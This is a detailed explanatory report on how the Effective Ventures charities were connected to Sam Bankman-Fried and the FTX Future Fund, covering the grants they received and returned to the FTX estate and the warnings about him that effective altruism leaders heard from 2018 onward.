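# Effective Ventures and FTX before the collapse: the grants, the ties to Sam Bankman-Fried and the early warnings

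## Who connected Effective Ventures to Bankman-Fried

Effective Ventures (EV) was the joint name of two charities, one British and one American, that provided a legal home for many of the main organisations of effective altruism. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of its best-known donors. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 with more than $8 billion of its customers' money gone, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Before the collapse, EV's projects had received millions of dollars from his philanthropy. Two philosophers who were EV trustees also worked on that philanthropy, which Nick Beckstead ran and Will MacAskill advised. By then, both men had had ties to EV for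 about ten years, and MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried for about as long.

### Two charities and a confusing name

The British charity came first. Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, dates it to the end of 2011, when MacAskill, his fellow Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, Ben Todd and 14 others decided to put two young organisations under a single charity. These were Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. The founders named the charity the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

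Over the next decade the charity and its American counterpart took in more projects, acting as what American non-profits call a fiscal sponsor. A project could hire staff and accept donations through EV without setting up its own charity. By November 2022 they sponsored about a dozen projects. Besides the original two, these included the grantmaker EA Funds, the donor-advice group Longview Philanthropy, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the magazine *Asterisk* and Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford.

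Each charity had its own board, but neither had a chief executive until after FTX failed, so volunteer trustees made executive decisions themselves and divided their time among all the projects. EV's only in-house lawyer started in July 2022 and covered the projects operating in Britain; the American charity had no full-time equivalent. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) wrote that he wished he had started expanding the board and stepping down from it as early as 2017 or 2018.

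In an account of 2018, "CEA" can mean either the whole legal entity or one project inside it. The two charities later became Effective Ventures, while the project that runs EA conferences, supports local groups and maintains the online EA Forum kept the name Centre for Effective Altruism. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) refers to the Centre's trustees and to the board of its "U.S. subsidiary", which were the boards of what are now EV UK and EV US. When Bankman-Fried sat on the CEA US board, he was a trustee of one of the two charities that later took FTX money.

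### Recruit, donor, employee, trustee

MacAskill introduced Bankman-Fried to the effective altruism movement, as he has said himself. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?*, he recalled travelling in 2012 to give talks on careers for 80,000 Hours, which he had recently co-founded. Someone put him in touch with Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had been active on a web forum about utilitarian ethics. They had lunch before the talk. Bankman-Fried was considering journalism, politics and "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. He also mentioned that his parents had raised him as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. MacAskill had never met anyone raised that way.

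TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* puts the first meeting in 2013. MacAskill, who was there, gave the year as 2012, speaking from memory some twelve years later, and Fortune (2022) also gives 2012. The two men met again at a vegan conference about six months after the lunch, which may well have been in 2013. By then Bankman-Fried had an internship at Jane Street, a quantitative trading firm. This impressed MacAskill, who was used to people agreeing with his arguments and then not acting on them.

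Bankman-Fried joined Jane Street full-time after graduating in 2014. Fortune reported him as saying that he gave away about half his salary, to animal-welfare groups and to organisations building up effective altruism. MacAskill told Greenberg that he did not know the share but found 50% plausible. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists Bankman-Fried among those who gave it between £100,000 and £400,000 in total, all of it before 2017. He also gave to CEA. Michael Lewis's biography *Going Infinite*, in a passage quoted in *How EA is portrayed in Going Infinite*, describes him as one of CEA's biggest donors during his Jane Street years.

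When Greenberg suggested that Bankman-Fried must already have been a major donor by the end of 2021, MacAskill said he was not. That is fair by the standard of a billionaire's giving, and Bankman-Fried's large donations came later. But five years earlier, as a salaried trader in his twenties, he had been one of the larger individual donors to an EV project.

In 2017 he left Jane Street and worked for about two months as CEA's director of development, a fundraising post. He then founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. TIME dates the launch to the autumn of 2017 and names Tara Mac Aulay, who had been CEA's chief executive, as his co-founder. (MacAskill told Greenberg he thought it was the end of 2016, which looks like a slip.) The founders planned to donate half of the profits to EA causes, and nearly all the first employees came from the movement. The starting capital did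 too, much of it lent by two EA donors, the former currency trader Luke Ding and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. Semafor's *Charity money launched Sam Bankman-Fried’s empire* reports that the loans carried 43% interest. Ding and Tallinn are also both on 80,000 Hours' list of donors, so the firm and the charity shared some financial backers as well as staff.

Alameda's other managers left in April 2018 after a failed attempt to remove Bankman-Fried. He kept the company and his seat on the CEA US board. Semafor reported, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter, that he stayed on the board until 2019. MacAskill has since largely confirmed this, saying that Bankman-Fried was a member in early 2018 and agreed to step down when the charity began to reform the board in mid-2019.

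The start of his term is less certain. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends among Alameda's early staff, wrote on Twitter that it ran from 2016. If so, Bankman-Fried became a trustee while he was still a trader and a donor, and for two months in 2017 he worked for an organisation he also helped to govern. His term ended shortly after he launched FTX in the spring of 2019. Alameda continued to donate, and 80,000 Hours records between £50,000 and £100,000 from the firm over 2018 and 2019.

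### The Future Fund

FTX made Bankman-Fried a billionaire, and by 2021 he had a philanthropic body, the FTX Foundation. One of its early projects, which EA Forum editors date to July 2021, was a plan to make the exchange carbon-neutral and pay for climate research. On 28 February 2022 the foundation launched the Future Fund, the branch that mattered most to EV, to make grants and investments meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

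In its launch post, the FTX Future Fund promised to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could "in principle" deploy up to $1 billion. It would approach the higher figure only if it found enough good projects. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from three colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, who all later pleaded guilty to fraud.

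The fund listed its areas of interest as the safe development of artificial intelligence, the prevention of catastrophic pandemics, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers, and effective altruism itself. Its interest in effective altruism made EV's projects natural applicants. Beckstead wrote in the comments that the team disagreed about priorities but had a "more robust interest" in neglected existential risks, such as those from AI and biology. In another reply, the team described the work as "highly continuous" with that of Open Philanthropy, the foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which was already the movement's largest funder.

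What the fund wanted to do differently was to find projects quickly and with few staff. At launch the team had four members: Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. They had no specialist officers for any of their areas. Instead they planned to test several ways of giving money away, and three of these bear on the payments to EV:

- An open call, which ran until 21 March 2022, let anyone apply for any amount. About 1,700 applications came in.
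- The staff also made grants on their own initiative, outside the call. The fund labelled these "staff-led".
- Regrants came from outsiders. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022), in *The Future Fund’s regranting program*, offered independent, part-time grantmakers budgets of between $250,000 and a few million dollars each, to spend within about six months. The first cohort had 21 members.

If a grant to EV was staff-led, Beckstead's small team had both proposed and approved it, whereas if it was a regrant, someone outside the team had picked EV. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead explained that the regranting programme was also meant to favour new projects over established EA organisations, so a regrant to an old EV project went somewhat against its purpose.

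The speed caused administrative problems that applicants noticed. In a comment under the launch post, a research office at the University of California, Santa Cruz, asked for the foundation's full name, physical address and proof that it legally existed. Staff at the Irvine campus wrote, in a comment that appears in another copy of the FTX Future Fund (2022) post, that they could not confirm its tax-exempt status, which state law required them to do. These comments suggest that a fund planning to move nine figures in a year had not yet sorted out the paperwork that universities expect of any sponsor, though they don't point to fraud.

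### Beckstead and MacAskill on both sides

Beckstead had been part of EV from the beginning. In a comment under *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* (2023), Ord called him one of CEA's three founding trustees, along with Ord and MacAskill. Beckstead had started Giving What We Can's first American chapter as a doctoral student at Rutgers University. According to the EA Forum wiki, he then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at Open Philanthropy, where he oversaw much of the grantmaking on global catastrophic risks, and became CEO of the FTX Foundation in November 2021. He remained an EV trustee throughout his time at the foundation, but he may not have served continuously before that. One commenter under the announcement could not rule out that the philosopher Hilary Greaves had held his seat for a time around 2018.

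Sources differ on Beckstead's title. The Future Fund's launch post lists him as "CEO" in a line about the fund's own team, whereas the Associated Press, in Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022), called him CEO of the whole FTX Foundation. A commenter under MacAskill's *Personal reflections* called him the foundation's president, and TIME said only that he led the fund. The fund was not the whole foundation, as Beckstead (2022) noted in *Future Fund June 2022 update* that the update left out a range of other FTX Foundation activities. The evidence mostly fits the reading that he was CEO of the foundation and that the Future Fund was his main work.

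Beckstead has said little in public about how he came to the job. He declined to answer detailed questions from TIME, citing an investigation that EV had commissioned. In *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*, he explains only why he stepped down from both boards on 23 August 2023. He writes that he had kept out of all EV business connected with FTX's collapse since November 2022, which had made it hard to contribute. The fullest account of how the foundation took shape therefore comes from MacAskill, who has an obvious interest in how readers see his part in it.

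In the account MacAskill gave Greenberg, he had no contact with Bankman-Fried during 2020. He got back in touch in early 2021, after the size of the FTX fortune became public, mainly to ask whether Bankman-Fried still meant to give it away. Bankman-Fried said that he did, but probably some years later. By the end of the year, Bankman-Fried's timetable had moved up. Beckstead was in charge of the foundation, and Bankman-Fried was talking of giving something like $100 million over the following year and eventually many billions. MacAskill met both men on a trip to North America and began discussing strategy with Beckstead, a fellow EV trustee with whom he had worked for many years. Those talks led to his advisory role, which he tried out in about January 2022 and held, unpaid and part-time, until the collapse.

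The work, as he describes it, was mostly high-level strategy, such as which programmes to run and how to divide money among AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other causes. But he was more involved in running the fund than the word "adviser" might suggest. He had a say in whom to hire and how fast, and he was one of the people employees could go to about problems with a colleague. The fund listed him as a team member from the first day. He also signed the resignation letter of 10 November 2022, in which the team, by then five people including Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and Avital Balwit, wrote that they were "no longer employed by the Future Fund". That wording doesn't fit an unpaid adviser well, but a joint letter written in a crisis is weak evidence about anyone's contract.

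MacAskill also influenced the fund's name. Bankman-Fried wanted everything to be called FTX Foundation. MacAskill thought it was a mistake to tie a philanthropy to a company, especially a crypto company, and compared it to calling Open Philanthropy the "Facebook Foundation". He pushed for a separate brand, which became the Future Fund. The separation was only partial. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), published on the fund's own website, introduced it as the "FTX Future Fund", and most people kept using that name.

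It is harder to establish how close the two men were. MacAskill told Greenberg that they had met one on one perhaps half a dozen times and more often in groups, always to discuss philanthropy and never simply as friends. But in an invitation obtained by TIME to an August 2022 dinner for his book, he called the host "my friend, Sam Bankman-Fried". A working relationship that both sides described warmly would explain both statements.

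| Person | Role at EV (formerly CEA) | Role in FTX's philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Donor to 80,000 Hours and CEA before 2017; CEA director of development for about two months in 2017; CEA US board from 2016 (by Vaughan's account) to 2019 | Main funder of the FTX Foundation, until November 2022 |
| Nick Beckstead | Founding trustee of CEA; on both EV boards until 23 August 2023 | Head of the FTX Foundation and the Future Fund, November 2021 to 10 November 2022 |
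| Will MacAskill | Founding trustee of CEA; still on EV's board in November 2022 | Unpaid, part-time adviser to the Future Fund, about January 2022 to 10 November 2022 |

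## What FTX paid to Effective Ventures projects

In 2022 the two EV charities, EV UK and EV US, received $26,786,503 from FTX and the FTX Foundation. The exact figure is known because they later paid the same amount to the FTX estate, the bankrupt companies under new management. Robinson (2023) announced the two charities' settlements with the estate in *EV updates*. Zachary Robinson was then interim chief executive of EV US.

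*Charity Inquiry* (2024), by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, puts EV UK's part at $4,246,503. That leaves $22,540,000 for EV US, which is consistent with the court proceedings. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that FTX had asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a settlement of more than $22.5 million with EV US.

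The estate's motion, number 3745 on the court's docket, broke down the EV US money by project. According to a commenter who cited the motion in an EA Forum thread started by the user Habryka, $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship (a programme for high-school students), about $750,000 each was for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can, and most of the rest was for CEA and Longview Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund supported small projects aimed at the long-run future. It was part of EA Funds, EV's own grantmaker, and was unrelated to the FTX Future Fund.

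On those figures, CEA and Longview together received at most about $18.5 million, and probably a little less. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) mentions FTX money paid to EV US for another venture, Project Solve, which tried to interest young people in global problems. The commenter's breakdown covers only EV US, and no comparable breakdown of EV UK's $4.2 million has come out.

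### Earlier payments, and the gap in 2021

According to the same thread, EV US had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, nearly all of it in 2018. FTX did not exist until the spring of 2019, so the donor was presumably Alameda. Bankman-Fried sat on EV US's board at the time. 80,000 Hours reports receiving at most £100,000 from Alameda over those two years, so most of the $2.7 million must have gone to other parts of the charity.

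EV US kept this earlier money because it was harder to claw back. A clawback is a legal claim by a bankrupt company's estate to recover money that the company paid out before it failed. Gifts are easy to claw back because the estate can often win by showing that the company was insolvent when it paid and got nothing of comparable value in return, whether or not the recipient knew of any wrongdoing. A commenter in Habryka's thread thought that EV US probably had "zero viable defenses" for the 2022 payments. The 2018 payments were safer because most fell more than four years before the bankruptcy filing, an important threshold in the applicable law, and the estate would have struggled to prove that Alameda was already insolvent. The estate recovered all of the 2022 money and gave up its claim to the 2018 money.

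The estate also told the court that suing the many smaller recipients of money passed on by EV US would cost more than it was worth. It did pursue at least one other large charity, Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) reports two later settlements totaling about $21 million. The bank's share was $12.77 million, so the foundation's was about $8 million.

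EV US received nothing in 2020 or 2021, according to a comment under Robinson's announcement. For EV UK the evidence is less direct, because its financial year runs from July to June. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) disclose £1,478,708 from the FTX Foundation, and the next year's accounts disclose £2,766,546. The charity had to report these gifts because one of its trustees, Beckstead, also ran the foundation. (The accounts date his appointment to the UK board to 1 July 2021, about four months before he took the FTX job.)

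The two figures are marked in pounds but look very much like dollar amounts. They add up to 4,245,254, which is within 1,250 of the number of dollars that EV UK returned. If they are dollars, EV UK received nothing from FTX in the second half of 2021. If they are pounds, they come to well over $5 million, which is more than EV UK repaid for 2022, and the difference would have to have arrived in late 2021.

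The first half of 2021 falls in the previous year's accounts. The 2022 accounts give a prior-year figure for the trustees' book royalties but none for the FTX gifts, which is consistent with there having been no such gifts that year. The estate also released EV UK from all possible claims in return for the 2022 money alone, which it would have had little reason to do if there had been a recent payment from 2021 to recover. So 2021 was a year of planning, and no FTX money appears to have reached EV until 2022.

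About 65% of the FTX Foundation's gifts to EV UK arrived after 30 June 2022, in the last few months before the collapse.

### Why other totals are higher

Several larger figures have circulated, mostly because the Future Fund published the amounts it had *promised*. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported awards of $13.94 million to CEA and $15 million to Longview. The fund also announced $5 million for Atlas. Those three awards alone total about $33.9 million, some $7 million more than EV received from FTX for all its projects in 2022.

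Grants promised by Bankman-Fried's philanthropies were not always paid in full. Kahn gives two examples from outside EV. The news organisation ProPublica had a $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation but had received only the first instalment, with others due in 2023 and 2024. The research site Our World in Data was listed among the fund's grantees at $7.5 million, but its trustees had turned the offer down and it received nothing.

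Atlas received half of its $5 million through EV US. For CEA and Longview, only a combined maximum can be calculated. Even if they received all the unallocated EV US money and all the money that went to EV UK, they would have had about $22.8 million of the $28.9 million the fund had awarded them, so at least $6 million never reached them through EV. One could have borne much more of the shortfall than the other. If CEA got its whole award through EV US, at most about $4.6 million of the EV US money was left for Longview.

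Longview may have received more than the payments to EV US, because it joined EV only in January 2022 and then operated through both charities. EV's settlements would not include any money that the fund paid to a Longview entity outside EV.

TIME's figure of $33 million covers organisations connected to MacAskill, a wider group than EV's projects, so it doesn't measure EV's income. It could include the Global Priorities Institute, for example, an Oxford University research centre that shared offices with EV UK but was not part of it.

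| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $33 million | Awards to organisations connected to MacAskill, as counted by TIME |
| $28.9 million | Future Fund awards to CEA and Longview |
| $26.8 million | Payments to both EV charities in 2022, all returned |
| $25.2 million | Payments to EV US in 2018, 2019 and 2022 |
| $22.5 million | Payments to EV US in 2022 |
| $4.2 million | Payments to EV UK in 2022 |
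| $2.7 million | Payments to EV US in 2018 and 2019, not returned |

EV UK also spent about £1.5 million in the year to June 2022 on Lakeside, a property in Oxford meant as accommodation, expecting a grant for it from the FTX Foundation. EV UK later reported that it had received no dedicated funding for Lakeside and that the property was up for sale.

### What the grants were for

Kahn reported that the Future Fund had awarded $160 million by September 2022. CEA and Longview together accounted for 18% of that, or 21% with Atlas included.

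The Longview award was unusual because Longview was to pass the money on to research on global priorities, work on nuclear weapons policy and other areas. The fund regarded this as another experiment in regranting, with an organisation rather than an individual choosing the recipients. CEA's movement-building work was growing fast, with attendance at its main conferences rising by 170% in the year to June 2022.

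By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, which it sorted by subject and by how it had found them. Its own staff had found $73 million of these, including $24 million for effective altruism and a single $15 million item under "Other", which must be Longview's. Effective altruism received about $7 million more through regrantors and $3 million through the open call. If the June total included CEA's $13.94 million award, that award must have been in the staff-led group, because the other two amounts were smaller than the award itself. So Beckstead's team almost certainly both proposed and approved the two biggest awards to EV projects.

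Artificial intelligence accounted for $20 million of the fund's giving, or 15% of the total in June, which is less than the fund's reputation might suggest. Only one of the staff-led grants, for $5 million, came under that heading, and none of the large EV awards fits it. Some of the money probably reached AI work indirectly, since the Long-Term Future Fund paid for people to train in AI safety research and many people who worked on the subject attended CEA's conferences. EV also housed the Centre for the Governance of AI, but mainly within the British charity, for which no breakdown by project exists, so any exact figure for AI's share would be a guess.

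### How much EV depended on FTX

FTX was one of EV's larger funders but far from the largest. Effective Ventures' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), the tax filing of EV US, reports $75.4 million in contributions for the year to June 2022. Cause IQ, a database of American non-profits, gives $72.7 million for the following year. Together, those two years cover all of 2022, so the $22.5 million from FTX was about 15% of what EV US raised in that period.

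FTX supplied about 3% of the £116.8 million that EV UK received in donations and grants over the same two years. About two-thirds of that total came from Open Philanthropy. FTX supplied roughly 9% of what the two charities received together, ignoring any money they passed to each other.

The Charity Commission's *Financial history EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION* shows income rising from £18.6 million in 2021 to £140.6 million in 2022, just as FTX arrived, but most of that rise comes from a change in accounting. EV UK took control of EV US on 1 July 2021, so the 2022 figure covers both charities, while the 2021 figure covers only EV UK. The 2022 figure also counts as a donation the £27.8 million of assets that EV US already owned. Without that entry, the two charities raised £112.3 million, up from £39.7 million the year before. That growth is still remarkable, but the 2022 FTX money would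 explain less than a third of it, even if every dollar had arrived by June.

Some projects were more exposed than the averages suggest. Project Solve had no other funder and closed when FTX failed. Giving What We Can's $750,000 equalled about two-fifths of its recorded income for the year to June 2022, though some of the money may have arrived later. EV UK had spent money on Atlas while EV US held the funding, and when EV US set aside the remaining FTX money, EV UK had to cover a £1.4 million deficit from its general funds.

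EV was exposed to cryptocurrency in other ways too. In the year to June 2022, EV US received £6 million in cryptocurrency donations and sold only about £0.5 million of it immediately. EV's policy was to sell immediately unless the donor asked otherwise. EV UK recorded a loss of £5.2 million as prices fell, more than it ever had to return to the FTX estate. The accounts don't name the donors.

### Whose money it was

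Bankman-Fried was convicted on seven charges of fraud and conspiracy, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024). Prosecutors argued that Alameda could draw on FTX customers' deposits and had spent billions of dollars of them. Peter Easton, an accounting professor who traced the funds for the prosecution, testified that customer money had gone into businesses, property, political contributions and gifts to charity. A court later approved $8.7 billion in restitution to those who lost money, according to The Block's *Judge approves $12.7 billion settlement between FTX and CFTC* (2024).

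The verdict did not depend on tracing any particular payment to EV, and nobody has shown publicly which account each grant came from. The source hardly matters for the 2022 grants, because the companies behind the philanthropy could not cover what they owed their customers, and every dollar they gave away that year increased the shortfall. The Future Fund's main donors were Bankman-Fried, Ellison, Wang and Singh. Jason Halperin, the lawyer who led the Mintz investigation for EV, wrote in a comment on Robinson's post that three witnesses had testified that only these four people knew of the fraud.

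Alameda's 2018 donations must have come from the firm's own trading or from its lenders, because FTX had no customer deposits to take yet.

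## What leaders had been told about Bankman-Fried

Complaints about Bankman-Fried reached leaders of effective altruism more than four years before FTX failed. They came mainly from people who had worked with him at Alameda, and MacAskill has confirmed that he heard some of the complaints. MacAskill and his critics disagree about whether those people told him that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, or only that he was reckless and a bad manager.

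### The Alameda dispute

Alameda was in trouble within months of its launch. People familiar with the firm said Bankman-Fried had dismissed proposals for proper risk, compliance and accounting systems because they might slow down trading, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business as *Early Alameda staffers quit after battling Sam Bankman-Fried over risk, compliance concerns*. Alameda mixed its trading capital with its operating funds and kept poor records. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer who left in the dispute, told TIME that staff did not know how much money the firm had.

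In early April 2018 Mac Aulay and the other managers called Bankman-Fried to a conference room in Berkeley, California. In a planning document for the meeting, which TIME later saw, they accused him of "gross negligence", of knowingly breaking obligations to creditors, of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor performance. They did not trust him to meet investors alone, and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". The managers wrote the document to force him out, so it is not neutral. But they wrote it at the time, which makes it much better evidence than anything former staff said after FTX failed. TIME does not report that any EA leader outside Alameda saw it.

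The managers offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned as chief executive, and said they would quit if he refused. He has said the offer was $1 million. Two people who were there told TIME he sat in silence and then walked out. He turned the offer down the next day, and the managers left along with about half of Alameda's 30 employees. Some investors withdrew too, and the firm's assets fell from more than $100 million to about $30 million.

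Bankman-Fried told the Journal that the staff had left because of personal disputes and their own lack of productivity, and that Alameda had dealt with the problems they raised. But according to Fox Business, he had admitted in documents he wrote in 2018 that nobody had been making sure the trading and accounting were in order, and that the resulting "sloppy trades" had helped cause the clashes.

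Semafor's *Sam Bankman-Fried labeled ‘reckless’ in 2018 employee interviews* (2022) quotes employees' comments from what seems to be the same set of documents, a post-mortem by Bankman-Fried on Alameda's problems. One was that he had "repeatedly misled candidate hires, investors, and employees" about the firm's prospects and performance. Another was about his recklessness with EA money and his attitude to the law. Complaints about his honesty were therefore recorded in 2018, in a document of his own, years before the collapse.

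His ownership of Alameda was another grievance. Early executives believed they had an agreement that left him with 40% of the firm, according to a document TIME saw, but two people told the magazine he had registered himself as the sole owner. Ben West, who also left in the dispute, doubts it was that simple. In *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* (2023), he wrote that he had quit after about three months, before anyone signed the paperwork for his own shares. Alameda paid him their value in cash anyway, which he thought was fair and perhaps generous.

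Former staff and outside observers also disagree about the importance of a missing transfer of about $4 million in XRP, a cryptocurrency often called Ripple. CryptoPotato, a crypto news site, reported that Bankman-Fried eventually agreed to stop trading for two weeks while the managers looked for the tokens, and that they confirmed millions of dollars' worth were missing. He put the chance of getting them back at 80% and, according to one manager, hated the idea of telling investors. People inside the firm objected that if the tokens never turned up, investors would call it fraud to have counted 80% of them as assets.

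DL News lists the missing millions among Mac Aulay's reasons for leaving, though she also spoke of "100 small things" that Bankman-Fried had done. A commenter under *Personal reflections on FTX* described the split as an ethical dispute over whether to disclose the loss. West replied that this had not been his own main reason, and that he had looked up the agenda for the buyout meeting and found nothing about it. He did not think "benign management dispute" was a good description either.

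The agenda is probably the best guide to what the managers cared about as a group, though the episode may have mattered a lot to some of them. The tokens eventually arrived, according to a comment under *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022) by a former employee, evidently Bouscal. Bankman-Fried was right that they would turn up, but by then they had lost about 90% of their value, so Alameda still lost most of the money.

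### What MacAskill heard, and when

According to TIME, at least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. The magazine relied on emails and interviews with four people who knew of the conversations. It also reported that Mac Aulay and others began warning EA leaders in the weeks before the April confrontation, but MacAskill wrote in 2024 that he heard about the dispute only afterwards.

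These accounts may conflict less than they seem. TIME described warnings by several people to three leaders over many months, and did not say which leader heard what first. MacAskill was talking about the attempt to remove Bankman-Fried. He could have heard complaints in March without knowing that anyone was planning a confrontation.

The two accounts of what people told MacAskill are harder to reconcile. He remembers former staff calling Bankman-Fried reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and unwilling to accept a lower return when he could double down. MacAskill accepts that this foreshadowed what came later, but these criticisms all concern how Bankman-Fried ran a business. TIME's sources say that Mac Aulay specifically raised concerns about Bankman-Fried's honesty, his manoeuvring to take full control of the company after promising otherwise, and his inappropriate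 relationships with subordinates.

MacAskill has directly contradicted TIME about the relationships. He told Greenberg that he had not heard such allegations in connection with the Alameda split. In mid-2022 he learned that Bankman-Fried had dated one person at early Alameda, but nobody suggested to him that anything was bad about it.

MacAskill made no similar denial about dishonesty, to Greenberg or in his written account. A commenter on *Personal reflections* asked him whether former staff had raised ethical concerns as well as business ones, and no answer from him appears there. TIME also reviewed emails among senior EA leaders, apparently from late 2018, in which one person wrote that they had raised doubts about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness with MacAskill and that he had dismissed them as "rumor". TIME did not name the writer, and the email gives only one side of the exchange. But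 the writer sent it about four years before the collapse, when they had little to gain from inventing it. MacAskill probably did hear something about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness and gave it little weight.

MacAskill's explanation of how he weighed the complaints is plausible as far as it goes. He was more in touch with the people who had left Alameda than with Bankman-Fried, and he relied most on an investor who had been closely involved in the dispute. That investor put less money into Alameda afterwards but did not pull out. MacAskill concluded that the dispute was about whether the company was well run and would make money, not about whether Bankman-Fried was someone to avoid. He also believed the people who had left when they predicted that Alameda would fail, which would have made the matter seem less important.

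Several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investments checked a draft of this account and told MacAskill that it was accurate. They were in a good position to confirm what had happened at the firm and how their own views had changed, but not necessarily what Mac Aulay had said to MacAskill in private.

MacAskill told Greenberg that Bankman-Fried had written tens of thousands of words analysing the split and admitting mistakes. This may be the post-mortem that Semafor later saw, which included comments about misleading investors. MacAskill did not say when he had read it, and he now sees "notable omissions" in it, so he may have read a different version. If he read those comments in 2018, he had seen the allegation of dishonesty in writing.

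### The call from Stockholm

Bouscal told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018, had taken Bankman-Fried's side and was treating the matter as one person's word against another's. She said she was waiting with Mac Aulay at Stockholm airport during the call, and that the two women talked as soon as it ended. Unlike most of the reporting on the warnings, this account comes from a named witness and describes a particular occasion. But Bouscal was recalling it more than four years later, her account rests largely on what Mac Aulay told her, and the two were close friends who had once dated.

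MacAskill told Greenberg that he had no memory of threatening anyone and was distressed to read the claim that he had. He contacted the person, whom he did not name. By his account, they agreed the conversation had been heated but did not think he had meant to intimidate them. He also remembered the conversation being about something other than Alameda.

TIME does not quote Mac Aulay on the call, so both versions of her view come from someone else. Both could be true, since a well-known figure in a small movement can frighten someone without meaning to. MacAskill's claim about the subject of the call is harder to reconcile with Bouscal's memory. One commenter under *Personal reflections* found the claim hard to believe, because a mistake about the topic seemed unlikely and a lie seemed pointless. But a senior member of the movement told TIME that some leaders already distrusted Mac Aulay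 because of internal politics from her time running CEA. She and MacAskill therefore had other things to argue about, and one call could easily have covered more than one subject.

### What Beckstead and Karnofsky heard

TIME's sources said Mac Aulay and her colleagues also warned Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. The evidence for these warnings is much thinner than for those to MacAskill. TIME reported no particular conversation with either man and quoted no email to or from them, and neither answered its detailed questions.

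Sources told TIME that Beckstead, like MacAskill, had repeatedly heard that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, had inappropriate relationships with subordinates and had lied during his first months at Alameda. The senior member of the movement who spoke about Mac Aulay also said that both men had "significant amounts of evidence" that Bankman-Fried was not ethical, but this person had learned of the warnings only after the fact. The only public evidence that Karnofsky was warned is the word of anonymous sources, whose claim about him is less specific than the one about Beckstead.

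News of the split travelled widely. Three people at EA organisations told TIME that the movement's leaders could hardly have missed it. On 12 November 2022, the day after the bankruptcy filing, Kerry Vaughan, reporting second-hand, wrote in a comment under *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the basic facts had circulated among EA leaders and that some members of the Future Fund knew them. Another former employee replied anonymously that Vaughan's summary was inaccurate in places and that there was "no elaborate conspiracy". Bouscal thought Vaughan had overstated one point, about how Bankman-Fried had used his legal ownership against those who left, but had not got it fundamentally wrong.

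The Journal asked former staff about the same warnings. Some said they had shared their concerns with investors and members of the movement, but the Journal could not determine how detailed those warnings had been. None of those who left went to a regulator.

Accounts differ on whether people felt free to speak. One person who gave warnings told TIME that Bankman-Fried had threatened to destroy them and boasted that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him instead. Another early employee said that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged people who hoped to work in it from speaking up. But West told prospective recruits not to join Alameda, and Bankman-Fried did not seem to mind. West's severance agreement contained no clause against criticising the firm. Bankman-Fried may have treated West differently from the person who reported the threat, perhaps because West was talking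 to job applicants and not to the movement's leaders.

### Leaving the CEA board

Three accounts exist of how the charity handled Bankman-Fried's seat on the CEA US board after the dispute:

- Semafor, citing one anonymous person with knowledge of the discussions, reported that CEA's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices in 2018 and took no action.
- TIME reviewed emails showing that EA leaders were debating his place on the board by the end of 2018. One person whom CEA contacted at the time also told the magazine that the charity had carried out an internal investigation "relating to CEA and Alameda" in 2019, partly led by MacAskill.
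- MacAskill wrote that he asked the investor he trusted, some time after the split, whether Bankman-Fried should come off the board, and that the investor saw no need. A CEA employee with no connection to Alameda then suggested easing him out. This employee argued that Bankman-Fried did not make the board more diverse and brought no unique skills, and that CEA now employed former Alameda staff who were unhappy with him. He was also becoming busier, and he left in the mid-2019 reform of the board.

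MacAskill mentions no investigation, and CEA did not answer TIME's questions about one. Semafor and TIME may have been describing the same process, with one of their sources getting the year wrong. The 2019 inquiry may also have covered more than Bankman-Fried's conduct, since CEA and Alameda had shared staff and money. The emails do show that leaders discussed his suitability months before he left.

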